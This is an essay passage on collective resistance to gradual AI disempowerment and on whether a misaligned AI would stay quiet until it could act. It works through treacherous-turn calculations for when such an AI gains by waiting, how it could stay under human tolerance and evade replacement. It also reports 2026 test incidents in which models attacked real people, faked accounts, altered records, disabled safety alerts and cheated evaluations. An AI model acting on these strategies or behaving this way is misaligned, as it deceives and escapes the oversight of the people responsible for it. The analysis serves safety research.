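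If the range of possible thresholds is 30 units wide, paying one unit less saves one unit but raises the expected loss by the same amount. People who expect the others to pay therefore have a reason to pay too only if the range is narrower, such as 90 to 110.

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the general idea in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They found that fear of crossing a known threshold made collective action virtually certain. Not knowing how bad the disaster would be made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the threshold was. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), they varied the amount of uncertainty about the threshold. Behaviour changed sharply around a particular level of uncertainty, as the theory predicted.

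Even a badly defined threshold has some value. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites evidence that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none, although often not enough to avoid the disaster. It is less clear whether telling people the odds helps. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that groups in some experiments did better when they knew how likely each possible threshold was, but in others this knowledge had no significant effect.

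A society that loses control gradually is in much the same position as the players who do not know the threshold. Each step makes it slightly more likely that people will be unable to recover, but nobody can say that the next one will be decisive. People here are unsure which step will cause irreversible harm, whereas Schelling recommended making the intruder unsure when people will respond. People trying to stop a series of small steps would want to know the point of no return as precisely as possible, while their opponent remained unsure how much they would tolerate before it.

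### Would a society behave like ten people in a laboratory?

Conversation can help small groups resist a leader together, as it did for the two groups in Cason and Mui's games. But the players in those games knew when an attack had happened and who the victim was. If an attack came in small steps, people would first have to agree that there was anything to resist.

Talking also helps less when each person gains by leaving the contributions to others. In the experiments with a known threshold, the amounts that groups proposed, members pledged and members paid were closely related. When the threshold was uncertain, members pledged less than the group had proposed and then paid less than they had pledged.

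Larger groups make this worse. Suppose ten people together need to pay somewhere between 90 and 110. Paying one unit less raises the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points, an expected loss of 1.5, so the unit is worth paying. With 1,000 people and a threshold between 9,000 and 11,000, the uncertainty is proportionally the same, but one unit changes the chance of disaster by only 0.05 percentage points. That is an expected loss of 0.015, so nobody has a selfish reason to pay. The same scientific estimate could be precise enough for ten people to cooperate but much too vague for a thousand.

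Sometimes, however, only a few people have to decide. A handful of companies develop the most advanced AI, and a few governments could do much to restrain them, so a laboratory group may be a better model of their negotiations than of a public protest. Companies and governments also have lawyers, inspectors and long records of past dealings, which most experimental subjects lack, and they can sign contracts and punish those who break them. But like the public, they have no payoff table that everyone can read.

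Experiments of this kind are better at showing which conditions help than at predicting how often a society would succeed. A vague threshold would plausibly weaken cooperation among governments as it does among volunteers. But the success rates in Cason and Mui's experiments come from two small parties who faced no police, so they are not estimates of the chance that citizens who talk freely will defeat a dictator or an AI.

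### Losing control without an opponent

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence as AI takes over economic, cultural and political roles, without any single seizure of power. Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced the idea in 2025, and Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) summarises how they think it would happen. AI would replace workers and then the people who make economic decisions. It would produce a growing share of culture, and may exploit people's weaknesses in the process. Governments run by AI would become effective but no longer need citizens to take part, and institutions would slowly stop serving human interests.

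In another account from the same year, Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes less severe harms that accumulate and reinforce one another. They include manipulation by AI assistants, weaker digital and biological security, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. They wear down a society's ability to recover, until a further disturbance sets off an irreversible collapse. She compares the process to slowly heating a frog in water.

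Either process could continue even if people saw where it was leading. In the twelve-step example, looking ahead helps because one opponent takes every step and gives up when the group resists. Gradual disempowerment may have no such opponent, in which case defeating an early step would not stop the later ones. A newspaper replaces its reporters because its competitors are cheaper, and a ministry replaces its clerks because the software works faster. A newspaper that refuses bears the cost of resisting and prevents only its own small contribution, while the others carry on.

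People may also lose their means of resistance as the small steps accumulate, as in the table of rising costs. Employers have to listen to workers they need, and a government that depends on taxes from people's wages has a reason to keep those people content. As AI does more of the work, a strike costs employers less, and people have less to bargain with by the time they decide to object.

Many of the steps would also be welcome. People who get a faster diagnosis or a cheaper lawyer from an AI benefit immediately, while their share of any loss of human influence is small and uncertain. In Luo and Przeworski's model, voters keep a leader they like for a similar reason.

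In Kasirzadeh's account, accumulated damage could cause a collapse that people would want to avoid, but nobody knows how much damage it would take. The threshold experiments suggest that warning people of a collapse at an unknown point is better than not warning them, but probably won't keep a large group cooperating. A slow decline with no identifiable point of collapse would be even harder to organise against.

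### Would people really stay passive?

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks these accounts leave out organised resistance. He objects that they trace how each harm worsens the others but largely ignore reactions that would slow the process. The people in them watch their own decline, although disruptive technologies have repeatedly led to organised opposition. He expects that some groups would fight back after losing their jobs or independence, while others would defend AI because their incomes depended on it. This could cause serious social conflict long before AI had the power it gradually gains in these accounts.

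His two main historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke the machines that threatened their livelihoods in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the early 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. Both are good evidence against the view that people always let gradual change pass, because mechanisation spread gradually and workers saw what it was doing to them without a single dramatic event such as a stolen election.

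These episodes of machine-breaking are weaker evidence that resistance would prevent disempowerment. Jedlička himself says that their direct effect was often short-lived, and the machines spread anyway. The workers who broke the machines were also the first people the machines hurt. A society can contain much resistance and still lose control if its groups resist one at a time, each after the previous one has lost. In the twelve-step example, 96 people resisted and the opponent still took everything.

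Jedlička chose his examples to show that people can resist technology, and he describes his review of the past as cursory. Estimating how often people do resist would also require counting the technologies that displaced workers without a revolt. The Luddites are enough to support his main point, that a forecast should include several possible paths, some of which stop or reverse. He does not claim that history will repeat itself.

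Kulveit and colleagues also have a partial answer. According to Jedlička, they briefly consider a conflict but assume that security forces with AI would keep a revolution under control. The disagreement is therefore more about whether people's objections would still have any effect than about whether people would object. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire, as many did in Belgrade, but such a refusal would achieve less as machines took over more of the work of repression.

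More recent examples suit Jedlička's argument better. He points to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023, whose demands included rules on the use of AI. They were resisting a change that had only just begun. They also had advantages that the Luddites lacked, including a legal union, a list of demands and a contract that expired on 1 May, so every member knew when to act. The local campaigns against data centres in 2026 had similar advantages. In both cases an institution had set a date by which people had to decide on part of a gradual change.

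Jedlička also notes that AI now threatens highly skilled workers, who may be better able to organise than earlier victims of automation. A strike by programmers is expensive for a company that still needs them, but it would achieve much less once an AI could do their work.

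## Could a misaligned AI keep its actions too small to provoke a response?

People lose bargaining power as AI takes over their work, so a misaligned AI that expected resistance would have a reason to put off conflict. In the meantime, it could take a little at a time (salami tactics) or do nothing that anyone would object to.

### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI that wants something its developers would reject and understands that they will retrain it or switch it off if they find out. While it is weak, it passes its tests and does its work, as a safe AI would. Once nobody can stop it, it stops cooperating and pursues its own aims. Bostrom called this change the "treacherous turn". He imagined that in the years before it, people would see smarter systems cause fewer accidents and conclude that smarter AI is safer.

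Such an AI can gain a lot by waiting. Suppose it values success at 100 and a failed attempt, which ends in its shutdown, at 0. Its chance of success is 10% this year, 50% next year and 90% the year after. Each year there is also a 10% chance that its developers replace it for commercial reasons. Acting now is worth 10 on average, while waiting two years is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 90, or about 73.

The argument assumes that the AI has bad aims, cares about what happens after its current task, knows that people could stop it, and judges its own strength fairly well. It also assumes that the AI can keep up its good behaviour for the whole wait. If all this were true, people would have no incident to unite around until it was too late.

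### Would a failed attempt come first?

In a 2020 post, *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, Evan Hubinger, who now works at Anthropic, thought a warning shot for deceptive AI was unlikely. He expected most advanced AIs to be alike, because training one is so expensive that companies would run many copies of a few models. If the first advanced system was deceptive and its developers missed this, the copies could all turn on people at the same time.

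Researchers Rohin Shah and Daniel Kokotajlo argued about this in the comments. Shah thought Hubinger was assuming that AIs would jump suddenly from barely being able to deceive anyone to carrying out a coordinated takeover. He expected clumsy attempts along the way if abilities grew gradually.

Kokotajlo replied that even if all of an AI's abilities improve gradually, its first takeover attempt won't necessarily be clumsy. The AI needs to be good at taking over, at deceiving people, and at knowing whether it could succeed. If it learns to deceive and to judge its chances before it is able to take over, its first attempt will probably work. He compared the AI to a crew planning a mutiny. The captain may get no warning, because sensible mutineers keep quiet until enough of the crew is on their side.

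Shah accepted that there might be no failed takeover before a successful one, but he didn't think this mattered much. People often deceive one another without trying to rule the world, and he expected AIs to do the same. An AI might trick a chief executive into handing over the company's money. Kokotajlo objected that people would punish the AI for this, so a patient system would not try it.

Shah then estimated how likely various warnings were, assuming gradual progress and AIs that were capable of the harm in question and still misaligned:

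| Kind of warning | Shah's estimate |
|---|---|
| Some damage, mostly to reputation and trust | 95% |
| Something comparable to a crime, such as embezzlement | 90% |
| Major damage that would be huge news | 60% |
| A failed attempt to take over the world | 20% |

Kokotajlo thought a smaller warning would make institutions only moderately more careful, while Shah expected it to make them much more careful.

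The events of 2026 partly support both Shah and Kokotajlo. AI agents deceived people and broke into companies' computers long before any could take over the world, as Shah predicted. But the break-in at Hugging Face led to a partial pause at one company, some outside evaluation and an accord that no court can enforce, which is closer to the moderate response Kokotajlo predicted. Hubinger's stricter standard for a warning about deception requires a model in ordinary use to cause obvious harm while trying to avoid detection. The break-in doesn't meet that standard because it happened during a test.

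### Systems that misjudge their chances

An AI may believe it is ready when it isn't, but in the example above it would have to be badly wrong. Waiting is worth 73, so the AI would act this year only if it thought its chance of success was above 73%, when the true figure is 10%.

An AI would make a mistake this large only if it developed ambitions before good judgement, which is the opposite of the order Kokotajlo feared. This could happen, because a model might be excellent at breaking into computers but bad at predicting how quickly governments would react. A more capable AI could avoid the mistake by leaving a wide margin of safety or by testing its plan in a simulation first.

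### Many AIs, one of them rash

Suppose there are 20 misaligned AIs, and each has an independent 10% chance of doing something rash this year. The chance that at least one does is about 88%. People would then get a warning even though 18 or 19 of the AIs were probably still waiting.

This requires the AIs to differ from one another, or at least to make their decisions separately. Shah thought they would differ, because companies adapt AI systems to very different jobs. If Hubinger was right and the 20 were copies that always reached the same decision, the chance would stay at 10%. But a mistake by one copy would then be evidence against all of them, so people would learn more from it.

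More capable AIs might recognise that they share an interest in waiting and agree to wait. A patient AI could also report a rash one to its developers, which would remove a danger to the patient AI's plans and make it look trustworthy.

### An AI with its own deadline

If an AI expects its developers to replace it next month with a model that has different aims, it has little reason to wait for a better moment to act. In the example, the AI has a 10% chance of success if it acts now and a 50% chance if it waits a year and is not replaced. It acts at once if the yearly chance of replacement is above 80%. At 75%, waiting a year is still better, because it gives a 12.5% chance of success (a quarter of 50%).

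The AI has to know that it will be replaced and believe that its successor won't pursue the same aims. A more capable AI might get around the deadline by hiding a copy of itself or by influencing its successor's training. It might also do nothing because it believes its successor will share its aims, which could be true if advanced AIs are as alike as Hubinger expected.

An AI whose aims end with its current task is in a similar position. If it wants only to pass a test that ends tonight, it gains nothing from good behaviour that might bring benefits in two years.

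### Guessing how much people will tolerate

An AI that takes small steps needs to know how small they must be. Suppose people will respond to some level of harm between 0 and 100, and the AI thinks every level is equally likely. If it takes 25 units, it has a 25% chance of setting off a response and losing everything. What it should do depends on how much it values being able to carry on afterwards:

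| Value of carrying on | Amount that brings the AI the most on average | Chance of a response |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 0 | 0% |
| 50 | 25 | 25% |
| 0 | 50 | 50% |

An AI that is unsure how much it can take before humans respond will take nothing if it has a valuable future to protect, but a great deal if it expects to be replaced anyway. This uncertainty therefore mainly restrains the AIs that have the most to gain by waiting, at least until they are strong enough to ignore a response.

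A more capable AI could try to learn how much it could do without provoking a response. It could read how people reacted to other systems' misbehaviour, which journalists and companies documented in detail in 2026. It could also start with very small steps and stop at the first complaint. But each step would risk provoking a response. If that risk were 5% per step, 20 steps would have about a 64% chance of provoking at least one.

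Even a brilliant observer might misjudge the threshold for a response, because it depends on what people expect one another to do. An AI that had used the reaction to Mrinank Sharma's resignation as a guide would have been surprised by the reaction to Jacob Coxon's.

### The July test of Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported one of the clearest recent examples of an AI misjudging what it could get away with. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in July 2026 in which seven models attempted security challenges on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. It counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, spread across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

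In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a real software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

In October, AISI published a longer investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). It recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The model frequently gave poor reasons for believing that its targets were part of the exercise. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the model attacked just as often when the researchers repeatedly told it that its target was a real person. Its mistakes all favoured continuing, since it never gave a bad argument for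 believing that a simulated target was real.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found unauthorised actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Its behaviour therefore varied considerably between runs, and a few rash runs were enough to expose it. Behaviour also differed between models. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that when Anthropic replayed the main incident from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models.

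But separate runs of an AI sometimes work together. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it left. They did this without any apparent long-term plan, which suggests copies of a more capable AI could find one another too.

### Were these systems careless?

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that an outsider warned publicly that the model's code was harmful, and that the model kept trying until its run reached a fixed limit. A careful AI that was waiting for a better time to act would have stopped much earlier. Mythos 5 deceived people and altered some of its earlier activity to look harmless, but it did so to complete a task. AISI points out that in some runs, faulty instructions had led the agent to believe that there was no permitted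 solution.

Anthropic disclosed a milder set of cases on 9 October. During tests and internal work, its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic described most of this behaviour as persistence, in which a model works around a restriction instead of stopping. The company considered the impact minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic thought the model was making up example text and was not trying to deceive anyone.

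These small actions did provoke a response, though one far short of a shutdown. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, American officials said on the day of the disclosure that AI companies must now notify anyone affected by such incidents.

An earlier AISI study is also consistent with carelessness. It gave five leading models 475 tests each, and all five cheated. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that stronger models did not cheat more often than weaker ones, and that AISI did not think the models were trying to deceive anyone. But when researchers asked about the cheating, the models identified it and called it wrong less than half the time.

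### What nobody detected

People can count only the violations they detect, and careless ones are easier to detect. Suppose AIs commit 100 careless violations and 100 careful ones, and monitors catch 90 of the careless ones but only 5 of the careful ones. About 95% of the recorded violations would be careless, even though only half of all the violations were.

Even careless conduct can go unnoticed for months. Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a longer delay. The company searched about 141,000 records of its models' work and found three intrusions into other organisations' systems. It then found a fourth, from January, in a batch of records that the search had missed. A later search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. This is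 fairly good evidence that few such intrusions had escaped notice, but the searches were retrospective and the models had made little effort to hide their actions.

AISI had no monitor watching the test as it ran, so it caught Mythos 5 through general security monitoring, about three days after the behaviour began. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in the summer's incidents.

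Monitoring is also becoming harder. Developers often use one AI to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to.

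Models' control over their visible reasoning has grown quickly in OpenAI's own tests. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that when researchers told models to alter that reasoning, GPT-5.5 Thinking did so 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. Being able to hide something on request doesn't mean that a model tends to hide things unprompted, and Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as its predecessor in a simulation of ordinary coding work.

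Reading more of a model's reasoning can even mislead the monitor. In a simulated security test, an AI monitor missed 19% of the records in which another model had broken the rules, and 51% when it also saw that model's full reasoning. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports these figures and notes that OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the result. The monitor may have missed more because it accepted the other model's excuses, which would be worrying given how readily Mythos 5 produced them.

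A few incidents also suggest more than carelessness. In October, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened or turned off alerts meant to report misbehaviour. It said it had no satisfying explanation yet and was checking whether its models tended to avoid monitoring more generally (ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026)). IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a training episode in which an early version of a model considered how to hide its actions but left this out of its written reasoning. People found out in both cases, so neither shows that AIs can already hide their actions for long.

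### What can people learn from a quiet year?

If a year passes without a visible incident, people might take this as a sign that AI has become safe, and they would be partly right.

Before the year begins, imagine that people think an AI is 50% likely to be safe, 30% likely to be misaligned and careless, and 20% likely to be misaligned and careful. A safe AI still has accidents, so it has a 10% chance of a visible incident in a year. A careless one has an 80% chance. A careful one tries to look safe, so its chance is also 10%. Multiplying each starting belief by the chance of a quiet year gives 45%, 6% and 18%. These add up to 69%, and dividing each by that total gives the new beliefs:

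| | Safe | Misaligned and careless | Misaligned and careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Chance of a quiet year | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Belief after a quiet year | 65% | 9% | 26% |

The chance that the AI is misaligned falls from 50% to 35%, almost entirely because the AI is now unlikely to be careless. A safe AI remains two and a half times as likely as a careful one, because both were equally likely to have a quiet year. More quiet years would not change this ratio, and the chance of a careful AI would level off at about 29%.

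A quiet year could weaken opposition to an AI that was still dangerous. If people were willing to act together only while they thought misalignment was at least 40% likely, they might start the year ready to act but lower their estimate below that threshold by the end. Each person would also expect less support, knowing that the others had seen the same quiet year.

Poor monitoring makes a quiet year less informative. If people notice only half the incidents they would have noticed before, a quiet year lowers the chance that the AI is careless only to about 21%, instead of 9%. An observer who didn't know that monitoring had weakened would be too reassured.

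If there is an incident instead, the chance that the AI is careless rises to about 77%, and the chance that it is misaligned in some way rises to 84%. Its developers will then try to retrain it. Suppose the retraining always stops careless behaviour, but half the time it does so by teaching the AI to avoid getting caught. The AI would then be about 55% likely to be safe and 45% likely to be careful. If the retraining produced a safe AI nine times out of ten, the chance of a careful one would be about 14%. People would see the same improvement in behaviour in either case.

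Something like this has already happened with Mythos 5. Newer Claude models attacked much less often in the October studies. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggested that better training might be part of the reason, but AISI could not rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the test. Anthropic had the same problem in 2025, when it declined to report full results from tests of blackmail and other extreme behaviour because Haiku 4.5 often showed that it knew it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025).

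Telling a safe AI from a careful misaligned one requires evidence that one would produce more often than the other, such as results from a test the AI can't recognise. Suppose such a test catches half of all misaligned AIs and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If the AI passes it after the quiet year, the chance that it is careful and misaligned falls from 26% to about 16%. Passing several different tests would lower that chance further, provided the AI didn't pass them all for the same reason. If the AI recognises the tests, passing them is no more informative than the quiet year.

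AISI researchers have tried to build tests of this kind. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes realistic scenarios that vary conditions such as whether the model faces replacement, which is directly relevant to whether a deadline makes a model act early. In April, none of the models tested could reliably tell records of these scenarios from records of real use, though the study still listed models' awareness of testing among its limitations. OpenAI is also investigating ways to monitor activity inside a model, which would depend less on what the model writes.
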